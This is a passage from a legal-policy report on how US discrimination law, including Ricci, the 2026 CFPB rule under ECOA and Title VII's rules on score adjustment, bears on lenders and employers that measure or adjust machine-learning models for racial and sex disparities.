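This is convincing for a model built from scratch, but much less so for a lender that already runs Model 1. The applicant in A can ask the lender to run her details through both models. If Model 1 approves her, Model 3 rejects her and the lender's records show that it switched only to narrow the racial gap, she has good evidence of why she was denied the loan. Kim could still answer that she was never entitled to Model 1. That answer may well succeed, but the argument then depends again on the disputed reading of *Ricci*.

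### Stricter readings

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), decided the year after Kim's article, the Supreme Court held that Harvard and the University of North Carolina had discriminated by giving weight to applicants' race. The majority reasoned that admissions are zero-sum, so an advantage for some applicants because of their race is a disadvantage for others. It also warned universities against giving weight to race indirectly, for instance through application essays. In a concurrence, Justice Gorsuch argued that Title VII imposes the same rule of individual equality as Title VI, which covers federally funded programmes, including Harvard's.

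A claimant could use this against a lender. If the lender has a fixed number of loans to make, its decisions are zero-sum too. And if separate cut-offs are unlawful, a training-time method that produces nearly the same decisions looks like an indirect way of using them. Lipton and colleagues made much the same point from the technical side.

Justice Scalia had gone further in his concurring opinion in *Ricci*. He argued that an employer who avoids a racial quota but intentionally designs its hiring to reach the same result still discriminates, "just one step up the chain". On this view, even choosing between two attribute-blind models because of their racial results would be disparate treatment. Scalia's main target was disparate impact law itself. He argued that it pushes employers into such decisions, and that the government may not require private parties to discriminate, just as it may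 not discriminate itself.

Neither opinion settles how the law treats Model 3. No other justice joined Scalia's concurrence, and the majority opinion he joined allows race-conscious design before a test. The universities knew each applicant's race and gave it weight, which is much closer to scoring-time use. Kim had expected a ruling against them to be specific to higher education, but some of the Court's language was broader. In 2024, however, the Court declined to review *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board*, in which an appeals court had upheld a selective public school's new admissions criteria. The school board had wanted more diversity, but the people who evaluated applications did not know anyone's race. The refusal set no precedent, but it left in place a decision that helps firms choosing between attribute-blind models.

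### From measuring to scoring

**Measuring outcomes.** An audit by itself changes nobody's result. The best argument against it is that the firm sorts people by race and probably means to act on what it finds. Kim cites a federal court that refused to apply strict scrutiny to the census question on race, because collecting demographic data is not the same as using it to treat people differently. In a 2007 case on school assignment, Justice Kennedy likewise listed tracking performance by race among the measures that were unlikely to need special justification. Using the attribute only for an audit is therefore safe under disparate treatment law, although a claimant could use the audit report as evidence of why the firm later changed its model. Separate rules govern whether a lender may collect the data.

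**Choosing between attribute-blind models.** This choice changes some applicants' results, and the firm's reason for it is a racial statistic, as in New Haven. In the firm's favour, it had to choose some model, it applies the same formula to everyone, and it didn't consider race when deciding any individual application. Title VII can also penalise an employer for refusing a less discriminatory alternative, so it can hardly forbid the employer to adopt one. Scalia would have replied that this shows what is wrong with the statute. Until a court agrees with him, an employer that picks a model like Model 3 before launch has a fairly strong legal position. The argument about less discriminatory alternatives helps a lender less if its statute has no disparate impact test.

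**Training-time use.** Constrained training fits the model to a racial target, such as a gap of no more than 12 percentage points, and a court could regard that as racial balancing. The firm can answer that the finished formula gives people with the same details the same score, whatever their race. Kim considers the law here quite uncertain. She thinks a method is most vulnerable when its only aim is proportional results, and easier to defend when the builder can explain each change, for instance that an input was unreliable or reflected past discrimination.

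In Rottman and colleagues' study of teachers, automatically penalizing group differences preserved more accuracy than removing inputs did. But a lawyer would find it easier to explain why the employer removed one questionable input than why a penalty slightly changed thousands of weights.

**Scoring-time use.** Separate cut-offs by race explicitly treat people with equal scores differently, and Kim herself expects courts to reject them when their purpose is to produce proportional results. She makes a narrower case for using race as one input among many when it makes predictions more accurate. For example, if unstable housing predicted reoffending less strongly for Black defendants than for white defendants, a model without race would overstate the risk of Black defendants with unstable housing. Including race would correct that error without aiming for any particular proportion.

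The difficulty comes from the Supreme Court's test for but-for causation in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), a Title VII case: change one thing and see whether the outcome changes. Changing an applicant's recorded race never changes the outcome of an attribute-blind model, but it will for some applicants if the model uses race as an input. Kim objects that courts should examine the designers' decisions, not change a variable inside the program. That is a fair point about where responsibility lies, but an applicant who would have been approved if recorded as a different race has a very strong case. After the Harvard decision, this is probably the weakest part of Kim's argument.

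### Deliberate use of a proxy

A firm can't avoid liability by replacing race with a proxy for it. Kim gives the example of someone who uses racial data to find close proxies for a group, then trains a model to exclude people with those traits. This is plainly disparate treatment because the designer intended to exclude the group, even though it is technically only training-time use.

Whether using a variable counts as disparate treatment depends on the reason for using it. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about a hiring preference for veterans, the Supreme Court distinguished between adopting a policy because of its effect on women and adopting it in spite of that effect. A lender commits disparate treatment if it uses postcode in order to reject people in group B. If it uses postcode because postcode predicts default, and knows that this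 will hurt group B, that knowledge alone does not make it disparate treatment, though the lender may face a disparate impact claim.

It is less clear whether the same rule applies when the firm wants to help B. Suppose the lender adds points for a postcode only because 80% of the applicants there belong to B. A strict reader would treat this like using a postcode to exclude B. Kim points to a Texas law that guaranteed university places to the top tenth of every high school class. Legislators passed it to increase racial diversity, and it worked partly because many Texas schools were segregated, yet the Supreme Court showed no concern about it in *Fisher v. University of Texas*. But class rank at least measures achievement, and a lender whose postcode bonus does not help predict repayment would have no comparable explanation. Removing a proxy that harms B is legally safer than adding one that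 helps B, particularly if the removed proxy was a poor predictor.

### Executive Order 14281

*Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), published in the Federal Register as Executive Order 14281 and signed by the president on April 23, 2025, argues much as Scalia did that disparate impact liability conflicts with equal protection because it all but requires businesses to consider race and balance their numbers. However, a president can't abolish disparate impact liability alone.

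| Area | What the order can change | What it can't change |
|---|---|---|
| Federal enforcement | Agencies give disparate impact cases low priority and review pending cases and existing court settlements | A later president can reverse the policy |
| Regulations | Agencies can start to repeal their own disparate impact rules | Repealing a rule does not amend the statute behind it |
| Statutes | Nothing directly | Title VII's disparate impact provision, which Congress added in 1991, remains law |
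| Private suits | Nothing directly | Workers can still sue under Title VII |
| State law | The attorney general looks for grounds to challenge state rules | A state rule stands unless Congress or a court overrides it |

The order requires agencies to carry it out "consistent with applicable law". In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its disparate impact rules for recipients of federal funds. Bains, a civil rights lawyer who worked in the Biden White House, objects that the department did not take public comment first. Bains also disputes the order's description of the law, under which any difference in outcomes can create a nearly insurmountable presumption of discrimination. An employer with good business reasons can generally keep its practice, and *Ricci* supports Bains on this point, since the Court held that a ratio of 0.54 did not come close to establishing liability.

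The order doesn't prohibit a firm from measuring its outcomes or choosing a model with a smaller gap, but it changes the legal risks. Federal agencies are now less likely to pursue an employer whose model disadvantages group B, and more likely to sympathise with an applicant in group A who objects to a correction. Members of B can still bring private suits, so an employer that leaves the gap uncorrected also takes a legal risk.

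### Federal action against state rules

States can impose their own disparate impact rules, and the administration has tried to stop them from doing so for AI. Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI rules, so in December 2025 the president issued a second order. According to Bains, the order directs federal agencies to argue that existing federal law already overrides those rules, a theory Bains calls far-fetched.

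The main test became Colorado's 2024 law, which required companies to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in areas such as lending and hiring, but exempted discrimination intended to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. xAI, the developer of the Grok language model, sued over the law on April 9, 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. The federal government joined the suit on April 24, the first time it had intervened in a case against a state's AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

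In its complaint, the Justice Department (2026) claims that the law violates equal protection in two ways, by making companies prevent unintentional disparate impact and by exempting discrimination that serves diversity. The exemption is easier to challenge, because it openly treated some discrimination as lawful depending on its purpose. The first claim has much wider consequences, because the same argument could apply to almost any disparate impact law. The department argues that companies that fear liability will adjust their systems until the disparities disappear, so the state is in effect forcing them to take race and sex into account.

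The court has not ruled on either claim. On April 27 a magistrate judge approved the parties' request to suspend enforcement, and on May 14 Colorado repealed the law and replaced it with one that takes effect on January 1, 2027 (LawFuel, *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act*, 2026). The suspension also covers replacement legislation from the same session, and xAI has until 28 days after the state adopts final rules to ask for an injunction. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed no such request by mid-November. The federal campaign continued after the repeal, and in July a further proposal against state AI laws still singled out the old Colorado law (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026).

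Even if xAI wins, the court might decide only what a state can require. A lender that chose Model 3 voluntarily could still argue that it had not discriminated. But if the court held that adjusting a model to reduce a racial disparity is itself discrimination, rejected applicants in A would cite the decision against private firms too.

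## What US lenders may collect, test and change

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) is the main federal statute on discrimination in lending. Congress passed it in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and in 1976 extended it to race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance. It applies to every kind of credit, including mortgages, credit cards and business loans. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B, which has separate rules for what a lender may ask and how it may use the answers.

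The lender with 10,000 applications for personal loans normally can't ask applicants whether they belong to A or B if these are racial groups, or men and women. The CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* forbids a lender to ask about the race, colour, religion, national origin or sex of an applicant, or of anyone else, in connection with a credit transaction. A form may offer titles such as Ms and Mr if it states that choosing one is optional. The lender can ask for an applicant's age.

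There are five main exceptions:

1. Lenders must ask most applicants for home loans.
2. Lenders that the small-business data rule covers must ask about a business's owners.
3. Any lender may ask in order to run a "self-test" of its compliance with ECOA.
4. A lender with a special purpose credit programme, which serves a group with particular difficulty getting credit, may ask what it needs to know to decide who is eligible.
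5. A lender may collect what a court or an enforcement agency requires for monitoring, including under a settlement.

The last exception would not cover a private agreement like Upstart's monitorship.

A lender can estimate race without asking anyone about it by running BISG on names and addresses it already holds. Card issuers and personal lenders therefore usually work with estimates, while mortgage lenders have recorded data.

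### Mortgages, small businesses and everyone else

The CFPB's *§ 1002.13 Information for monitoring purposes* requires a lender to ask for the ethnicity, race, sex, marital status and age of anyone applying for a loan to buy or refinance their main home, if that home secures the loan. The lender may put the questions on a separate form, which suits the design that keeps the answers from modellers. The lender must explain that the federal government wants the information to monitor discrimination, and applicants may decline to give it.

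If an applicant who applies in person or by video declines to give their ethnicity, race or sex, the lender has to record them as well as it can from the applicant's appearance or surname. Some labels in mortgage data are therefore loan officers' guesses, and an auditor should check whether the results change when those applicants are left out.

Rules under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act also require many mortgage lenders to report applicants' ethnicity, race and sex to the government. They cover some home loans that Regulation B's requirement does not. A lender that reported such data in any of the past five years can generally keep collecting them after it drops below the reporting threshold, which lets it compare one year with the next.

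In 2010, Congress ordered lenders to collect similar data on small-business lending, in section 1071 of the Dodd-Frank Act. The latest version of the rule, the CFPB's *Small Business Lending Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), took effect on June 30, 2026, but lenders do not have to comply until January 1, 2028. They will collect the ethnicity, race and sex of a business's main owners and record whether women or members of minorities own it.

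According to the summary in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the new version also leaves out merchant cash advances, agricultural loans and very small loans, and no longer asks for prices, reasons for denial or detailed racial categories. Auditors will be able to compare approval rates by group, but not the prices that approved businesses paid. Without the reasons for denial, they will also find it harder to explain a gap in approval rates. The CFPB justifies the cuts by saying that the extra reporting raised the cost of lending to small businesses.

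Card issuers and personal lenders have no equivalent programme. Unless they run a self-test, they have to rely on error-prone estimates.

### What the self-test privilege protects

A lender that looks for discrimination may produce evidence against itself. Congress therefore amended ECOA in 1996 to keep some test results out of the hands of regulators and claimants. The CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* sets four conditions for this privilege:

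1. The test is voluntary, so data collection that the law requires does not count.
2. The lender designed the test, and uses it, specifically to check its compliance with ECOA.
3. The test creates facts that nobody could derive from loan files or other records of credit transactions.
4. If the results show that a violation is more likely than not, the lender takes corrective action. Depending on the problem, it might offer a loan to someone it wrongly rejected, change a policy or retrain staff.

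The third condition excludes most of what a data scientist would call an audit. The typical privileged test uses pairs of fictitious applicants who differ only in race to see how loan officers treat them. A statistical analysis of existing loan files or mortgage data is not privileged. If the personal lender estimates race from the names in its files and finds an impact ratio of 0.70, a claimant can probably obtain that figure.

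The lender would be better protected if it surveyed its applicants about their race as part of a self-test. It would have to tell them that they don't have to answer, that it is monitoring its compliance with ECOA, and that the law forbids it to discriminate because of an answer or a refusal to answer. The answers would be new information, so they and the analysis based on them could qualify for protection, but the approvals and rejections would not.

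The privilege keeps a test result out of ECOA investigations and lawsuits, but a claimant who sues only under a state's lending law may still get it. The lender can share the result with an outside auditor, but loses the privilege if it voluntarily gives any part of the result to the public, an applicant or a government agency, or uses it as a defence. It therefore can't publish a reassuring ratio and keep the rest of the test privileged. The lender can also claim other protections, such as attorney-client privilege, where they apply.

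Lenders may use race data from a self-test only for testing. The CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* forbids lenders from considering the data when they evaluate creditworthiness. A lender that gave the data to its modellers for constrained training would be using them for a purpose other than testing. Replacing a model that proved discriminatory in the test seems permissible, since corrective action includes changing policies. Routinely using the data to choose between candidate models would be harder to describe as a self-test.

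### Why age can be an input

ECOA prohibits age discrimination in lending, but an exception in the Act allows lenders to use age in credit scores. The scoring system must be "empirically derived" and "demonstrably and statistically sound", which in practice means the lender has to base it on data and recheck it often enough to show that it still predicts repayment. The lender must not count old age against an applicant. Regulation B treats people 62 or over as elderly, and they must get at least as many points for age as the most favoured younger group.

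Suppose a lender's data suggest these points:

| Age | Points that predict repayment best | Points the lender may give |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 10 | 10 |
| 30–44 | 22 | 22 |
| 45–61 | 35 | 35 |
| 62 or over | 28 | 35 or more |

A lender can therefore deduct points from a 25-year-old for being young and give points to a 65-year-old for being old, but adding or deducting points for an applicant's sex would be unlawful.

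This rule is easy to check on a scorecard, but in a model made of hundreds of decision trees, age may raise one applicant's score and lower another's. Because age is an input, the lender could rescore each applicant over 62 with a younger age and see whether any of their scores improve.

A loan officer who decides without a scoring system has less freedom to use age. The officer can't reject someone for being 60, but may use age to interpret other facts, for example to judge whether a short work history means the applicant has only just entered the job market.

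Race and sex have no such exception. A lender may not take them into account "in any system of evaluating the creditworthiness of applicants", nor consider them in any aspect of a credit transaction, unless another law or part of Regulation B allows it. This rules out using race as an input or setting separate cut-offs by race. It is less clear whether it also rules out training a model with race labels and then running it without them. A lender could argue that the "system" is the finished formula, which does not use race, but a claimant could answer that the lender took race into account when building it. The wording is broad enough to make using race labels in training risky, even apart from the cases on employment and university admissions.

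### The 2026 rule on disparate impact

For almost fifty years, Regulation B recognised disparate impact claims under the name "effects test". The Federal Reserve, which then wrote the regulation, included the test in 1977 because reports by congressional committees showed that Congress wanted it. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on April 22, deleted the test and added a sentence stating that the Act does not provide for it. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted its proposal without changes. The rule took effect on July 21.

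The CFPB's main argument is that ECOA, which prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" a protected trait, does not refer to the effects of an action. The Supreme Court has found disparate impact liability in statutes that do refer to effects. Title VII, for instance, covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status, and the Fair Housing Act forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The Court has never decided whether ECOA allows disparate impact claims. Two federal appeals courts have assumed that it does, and two others have accepted such claims with little discussion, though the Supreme Court vacated one of those decisions on other grounds.

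The greatest difficulty for the CFPB is another section of the Fair Housing Act, the one that covers home lending. That section has no wording about effects either, but the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it allows disparate impact claims. The CFPB replies that the same section exempts property appraisers who consider factors other than race, and that this exemption would be pointless if only intentional discrimination counted. ECOA's exemptions, by contrast, protect lenders that ask about a protected trait or use it directly. The statutes do differ in this way, but the 2015 decision shows that a statute can allow disparate impact claims without wording about effects.

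The CFPB also shares Justice Scalia's concern that disparate impact liability pushes firms to balance their results by race. Some commenters replied that credit, unlike university admissions, is not zero-sum, but that is true only when a lender can make more loans.

### Proxies that help a group

Under the rule, lenders are still liable for disguised intentional discrimination. Neutral criteria violate ECOA if they function as proxies for a protected trait and the lender designed or applied them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of that trait. For example, a lender breaks the law if it uses postcode to keep out group B.

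The employment and admissions cases do not settle whether a firm may add points for a postcode because most people there belong to B, but the CFPB's commentary does for lenders. It also covers "advantaging", so a lender that adds the points in order to favour B commits disparate treatment.

Constrained training has the same problem, because it rewards details common in group B in order to raise B's approval rate. The lender could reply that those details also predict repayment, and the commentary does not specify what happens when a lender has both aims. Choosing Model 3 over Model 1 is still easier to defend, though a rejected applicant in group A could also base an argument on the word "advantaging".

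### Whether lenders may still estimate race

In fair lending, "proxy analysis" means estimating applicants' race or sex to compare outcomes, which is different from using a proxy to discriminate. Several commenters who supported the rule asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may continue proxy analysis, since other laws still expose them to disparate impact claims.

The CFPB declined, writing that guidance on ECOA compliance would probably be "too nuanced and detailed" for a regulation, and that it had neither the authority nor the expertise to advise on other laws. Husch Blackwell, a law firm, still interprets the response as a signal that proxy analysis is allowed, and advises lenders to keep doing it.

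That advice is sensible, but the CFPB's response is weak support for it because it neither approves nor forbids the practice. Regulation B offers a better argument. It forbids lenders to ask about race or consider it in a credit transaction, and a lender that estimates race to audit past decisions arguably does neither. The legal risk grows after the audit. In the same document, the CFPB objects to lenders using fair lending analyses to change unintended disparities. It also declined to say that statistics alone can never establish disparate treatment and left that question to the courts, so an unexplained gap can still help a claimant.

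The rule may also have narrowed the self-test exception. The exception lets a lender ask about race only to test its compliance with ECOA, and the CFPB now reads ECOA as not covering disparate impact. A survey done only to calculate an impact ratio might therefore not qualify, in which case the lender would lose both the privilege and the permission to ask. A lender would be safer if it designed the survey to check whether it treats similar applicants of different races differently.

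### Special purpose credit programmes

Until 2026, these programmes were the clearest case in which a commercial lender could use race when deciding on a loan. For example, a bank could reserve a programme for business owners of a particular race if a written plan showed that they probably would not get such credit otherwise, or would get it on worse terms. The statute allows for-profit programmes that meet "special social needs" and the CFPB's standards.

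Under the new standards, for-profit lenders can't use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for a credit programme. They may still use religion, marital status, age or income from public assistance, but they need evidence that each participant would not get the credit outside the programme because of that characteristic. The written plan must also explain why a programme open to everyone would not work. Opponents objected that no lender would produce such evidence, because doing so would amount to admitting that it otherwise discriminates.

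The CFPB relied partly on a 1976 congressional statement that the exemption was for people who would "effectively be denied credit". An industry commenter pointed out that the CFPB had given little weight to congressional history when it rejected disparate impact. The CFPB's legal position is stronger here than on disparate impact, because the Act expressly requires it to set standards for these programmes. Opponents can still argue that the standards defeat the provision's purpose if almost nobody can meet them.

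Loans made under existing programmes before July 21 keep their old treatment, according to Husch Blackwell. The CFPB also withdrew its advice on designing programmes, according to Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*. The rule leaves programmes run by nonprofits or authorised by law largely unchanged.

A commercial lender that wants to reach more people in group B can still do so in two ways without using race in its lending decisions. It can design a product for people of any race who have little credit history, which the commentary gives as an example of a permissible programme. It can also advertise to group B, because under the rule, encouraging one group to apply does not count as discouraging others. Advertising may bring in more creditworthy applicants from B, but it will not correct a model that scores them too low.

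### The lawsuits against the rule

Two groups of plaintiffs want the courts to strike down the rule. The first sued in Washington, D.C., on May 27, 2026. It consists of two nonprofits, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy, and two companies that test lenders' decisions and models, BLDS and SolasAI.

The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) disputes the CFPB's reading of ECOA. The Supreme Court used the phrase "on the basis of" in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), which established disparate impact under Title VII, and a Senate report on ECOA cited that decision. In 1994 the Justice Department and seven other federal agencies agreed that ECOA allowed disparate impact claims. In 1995 and 1997 Congress rejected bills that would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination.

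The CFPB answers that the Supreme Court in *Griggs* used "on the basis of" and "because of" interchangeably, so the phrase is weak evidence. It also gives little weight to Congress's later inaction. By the time Congress amended the Fair Housing Act, nine appeals courts had accepted disparate impact claims under it, far more than have ruled on ECOA.

The plaintiffs also challenge how the CFPB made the rule. They argue that it gave the public only 32 days to comment, over Thanksgiving, and that it did not consult small businesses as the law requires or weigh the costs properly. They add that Russell Vought, the acting director, had no lawful authority to issue the rule. The CFPB points to the number and detail of the comments as proof that people had enough time. A court that agreed with the plaintiffs about procedure could cancel the rule without deciding what ECOA means.

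BLDS and SolasAI allege that they have already lost work because lenders are cutting back on fair lending services. They have an interest in showing harm because they need it to bring the case. But their claim fits with what lenders' staff told Black and colleagues, which was that they tested mainly because of regulators' examinations.

The National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed the second suit in federal court in Massachusetts on October 29, 2026, more than three months after the rule took effect. They challenge all three parts of the rule: disparate impact, special purpose programmes and the narrower ban on discouraging applicants (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* described the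 legal battle as ongoing that day.

Even a final ruling on the regulation might not settle private claims. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts interpret statutes without deferring to agencies. A court could uphold the CFPB's procedure and still let a borrower bring a disparate impact claim, or strike down the rule and later hold that ECOA never allowed such claims. In the meantime, ECOA protects lenders who follow an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later invalidates it.

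### Where disparate impact claims remain

The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims, and mortgage lenders still face them. These lenders also have the best group data, so they can measure disparities accurately, as can outside researchers using the public records. Card issuers do not have this data or the same exposure under federal law. The CFPB's rule does not cover most car dealers that arrange loans. The Federal Reserve still writes the regulations for those dealers.

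State law covers more products. California, New York and Massachusetts allow claims based on effects, according to Husch Blackwell, and their attorneys general have signalled they will keep bringing them. In December 2025, New Jersey's civil rights agency adopted detailed rules on disparate impact under state law, including in lending. A lender that runs one model across the country has to consider the strictest of these states, because maintaining a different model for each would be expensive.

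A state can demand fair lending tests as part of a settlement, as Massachusetts did in July 2025 with Earnest, a student-loan lender. Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million, test its models regularly and oversee them more closely. After investigating the company's underwriting, the state's attorney general had alleged that its model used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and that Earnest had not tested its models for such effects. Like postcode, a college's default rate is a proxy that may also help to predict repayment.

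The attorney general also objected that Earnest automatically rejected applicants who did not have at least a green card. Regulation B lets a lender consider immigration status, but that did not protect the company from the state's objection. The settlement did not prove a violation and sets no precedent for other lenders. It shows that failing to test a model can become part of a case, which is a strong reason to continue auditing whatever happens to the federal rule.

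### The present position for each use

| Use of the attribute | Present position for lenders | Main condition or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for race or sex | Required for most home loans, and for covered small-business loans from 2028; otherwise generally forbidden | A self-test permits questions, but only to check compliance with ECOA |
| Estimating race or sex for an audit | Not expressly forbidden | The CFPB declined to confirm that it is lawful |
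| Auditing outcomes by group | Lawful with data the lender may hold | Analysis of existing loan files is not privileged |
| Choosing between attribute-blind models by group outcomes | No settled rule | Lowers the risk of Fair Housing Act and state claims, but may prompt a disparate treatment claim |
| Using race or sex in training only | Unsettled and risky | Regulation B bars considering either trait in "any system" of evaluation; self-test data are off limits |
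| Using race or sex in scoring | Generally forbidden | Some nonprofit and legally authorised programmes may still use them for eligibility |
| Using age in scoring | Allowed in a statistically sound system | Applicants aged 62 or over must do at least as well as the most favoured younger group |
| Using a proxy in order to help or harm a group | Disparate treatment under the CFPB's commentary | Unclear when the proxy also predicts repayment |

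## What US employers and hiring vendors may collect, test and change

A lender normally may not ask a credit card applicant about race, but a large employer asks nearly everyone who applies for a job. The question usually appears with one about sex on a voluntary page at the end of the online application, and the employer files the answers where recruiters and managers can't see them. Title VII does not expressly forbid asking, but if the person who rejected an applicant had seen the answers, the applicant could use that as evidence of intentional discrimination. Employers therefore kept group labels away from decision-makers long before they used machine learning.

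Unlike the credit statute, Title VII also states disparate impact liability in its text. In 1991 Congress added section 703(k), which makes the employer prove its business justification, a burden the Supreme Court had placed on the worker in 1989. The worker must normally identify the particular practice that caused the disparity. But if the parts of a decision process can't be separated for analysis, section 703(k) lets a court treat the whole process as one practice. This should help a worker challenge a model with thousands of weights, since she could attack its output without identifying which input caused the disparity.

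Employers therefore have better data than most lenders and a clearer legal reason to use it. They lack the self-test privilege that lenders have, so they usually run sensitive audits through their lawyers and claim attorney-client privilege.

### The federal workforce reports

Title VII requires employers to keep records relevant to whether they have discriminated, and lets the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the statute, require reports from those records. Since 1966, private employers with at least 100 employees have reported the number of their workers by job category, race and sex on an annual form, the EEO-1. For nearly a decade, the form covered only four minority groups. Employers classified people by looking at them, and the EEOC did not announce until 2005 that it preferred workers to identify themselves.

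Nobody can calculate a selection rate from an EEO-1 report, because it counts employees, not applicants. If a fifth of a firm's engineers belong to group B, the firm may have hired most of the applicants in B or very few of them. The reports are more useful for spotting an employer whose workforce differs from those of its competitors.

On July 21, 2026, the EEOC voted 2 to 1 to propose ending employers' demographic reports, as Olson and Savage (2026) reported in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*. The EEOC (2026) argues in its proposal that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate to improve their figures, and that the government may be violating the Constitution by making employers who face no allegation classify their workers by race. The second argument is doubtful because a federal court refused to apply strict scrutiny to the census question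 on race. The EEOC has a more practical argument in the time and money the reports take, which it once estimated at 5.2 million hours and $273 million a year.

Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democrat on the commission, voted against the proposal and said it would cripple the agency's ability to protect workers. The EEOC says it can still demand records when it investigates a particular complaint, but that works only if the employer has kept them. An employer that stops recording race and sex because the annual form is gone would also lose the records it needs to answer a claim.

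The duty to file remains until a final rule removes it. In November the EEOC did repeal workforce data requirements for federal agencies, according to Weinberg (2026) in *News & Commentary*.

### The Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule

Data on applicants come mainly from a different set of rules. In 1978 the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which cover anything an employer uses to choose people, from a written test to an interview. An employer that follows them works through three stages:

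1. Records. It records how many people of each sex, race and ethnic group applied and how many it selected.
2. Comparison. It calculates each group's impact ratio. Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, as evidence of adverse impact, the Guidelines' term for disparate impact.
3. Validation. If the procedure has an adverse impact, the employer must show that it measures something the job requires. It can show that scores predict performance, that the test samples the work itself, or that it measures a trait the work depends on.

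Machine-learning vendors usually rely on prediction, since they fit their models to performance ratings or the records of successful employees. The ratings may be biased, as in Rottman and colleagues' study of teachers, and a high correlation between a model's scores and the ratings would not reveal that bias.

The four-fifths rule is easy to calculate but unreliable for small numbers. Suppose an employer selects 10 of 20 men and 3 of 10 women. The ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.50, or 0.60. Selecting one more woman would raise it to 0.80, and the employer would pass. Even an employer that treats everyone alike will often fail by chance. If 50 men and 50 women apply, and each has the same 20% chance of selection, the lower rate will be less than four-fifths of the higher rate more than half the time.

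The four-fifths rule can be too lenient when the numbers are large. If an employer selects 50% of 5,000 men and 41% of 5,000 women, the ratio is 0.82, but the nine-point gap is about nine times its standard error, too large to be due to chance. Under the Guidelines, agencies may disregard a low ratio that rests on a few people, and may act on a ratio above 0.80 if the difference is statistically and practically significant. A ratio above 0.80 is therefore not proof of compliance, although some vendors advertise it that way.

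An employer also can't make up for a biased screening stage later in the process. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white ones. The Supreme Court held that this did not excuse the test, because Title VII protects the individuals who failed it. An employer whose software screens out too many people in group B can still be liable, even if its managers hire a large share of the group B applicants who pass.

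### The plan to withdraw the Guidelines

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel calls the Guidelines unlawful in its June 9, 2026 opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, and interprets section 703(k) much more narrowly than courts have. Under this interpretation, aptitude tests and similar requirements are presumed to be job-related, an employer needs only a rational business purpose, and the claimant must prove that an alternative would work equally well, including on cost.

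The opinion's complaint about paperwork has some merit. The Guidelines list 34 essential items of documentation for a study of whether scores predict performance, which is a lot for a firm without a staff psychologist. The opinion's reading of "business necessity" is less convincing. If any rational purpose were enough, the word "necessity" would add very little, and in 1991 Congress required employers to prove business necessity. The opinion also lacks the force of law, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out.

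The federal personnel office (OPM) removed references to the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations in July. The EEOC is withdrawing its version in two parts, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). It plans to rescind the section on validation directly through a final rule. Its agenda scheduled that rule for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. The EEOC must publish a proposal and take comments before it can rescind the record-keeping duties.

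By October the EEOC had sent a rescission of the Guidelines to the White House for review, the step before publication, Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The final rule does not appear to have been published by early December. If it is published, workers will still have the right to challenge a test, but employers will lose the government's account of how to defend one. Courts may continue to use the Guidelines' methods because they reflect decades of case law and testing practice, so an employer would be unwise to discard its validation studies.

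### The ban on adjusting scores

Section 703(l) of Title VII forbids an employer to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, "use different cutoff scores" or "otherwise alter the results" on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress added it in 1991 to end "race norming". Public employment offices had been converting applicants' scores on a federal aptitude test into percentiles within their own racial group, so employers could receive quite different scores for two people who had given identical answers.

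This rules out group thresholds. A hiring test with a pass mark of 70 for group A and 65 for group B is unlawful, even if the employer has good reasons for the two marks and they are more accurate than a single one. Adding five points to every score in group B is also unlawful, because it has the same effect. A vendor might argue that software that ranks CVs is not a "test", a word the section does not define. Even if a court agreed, an employer using group thresholds in that software would still be treating applicants differently by race, which another part of Title VII forbids.

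The section does not mention age, which is an exception here as it is in lending. The Supreme Court held in *General Dynamics v. Cline* (2004) that the federal law on age discrimination does not stop an employer from favouring older workers over younger ones. So federal law would probably allow an adjustment that helped applicants over 60, though some state laws also protect younger people.

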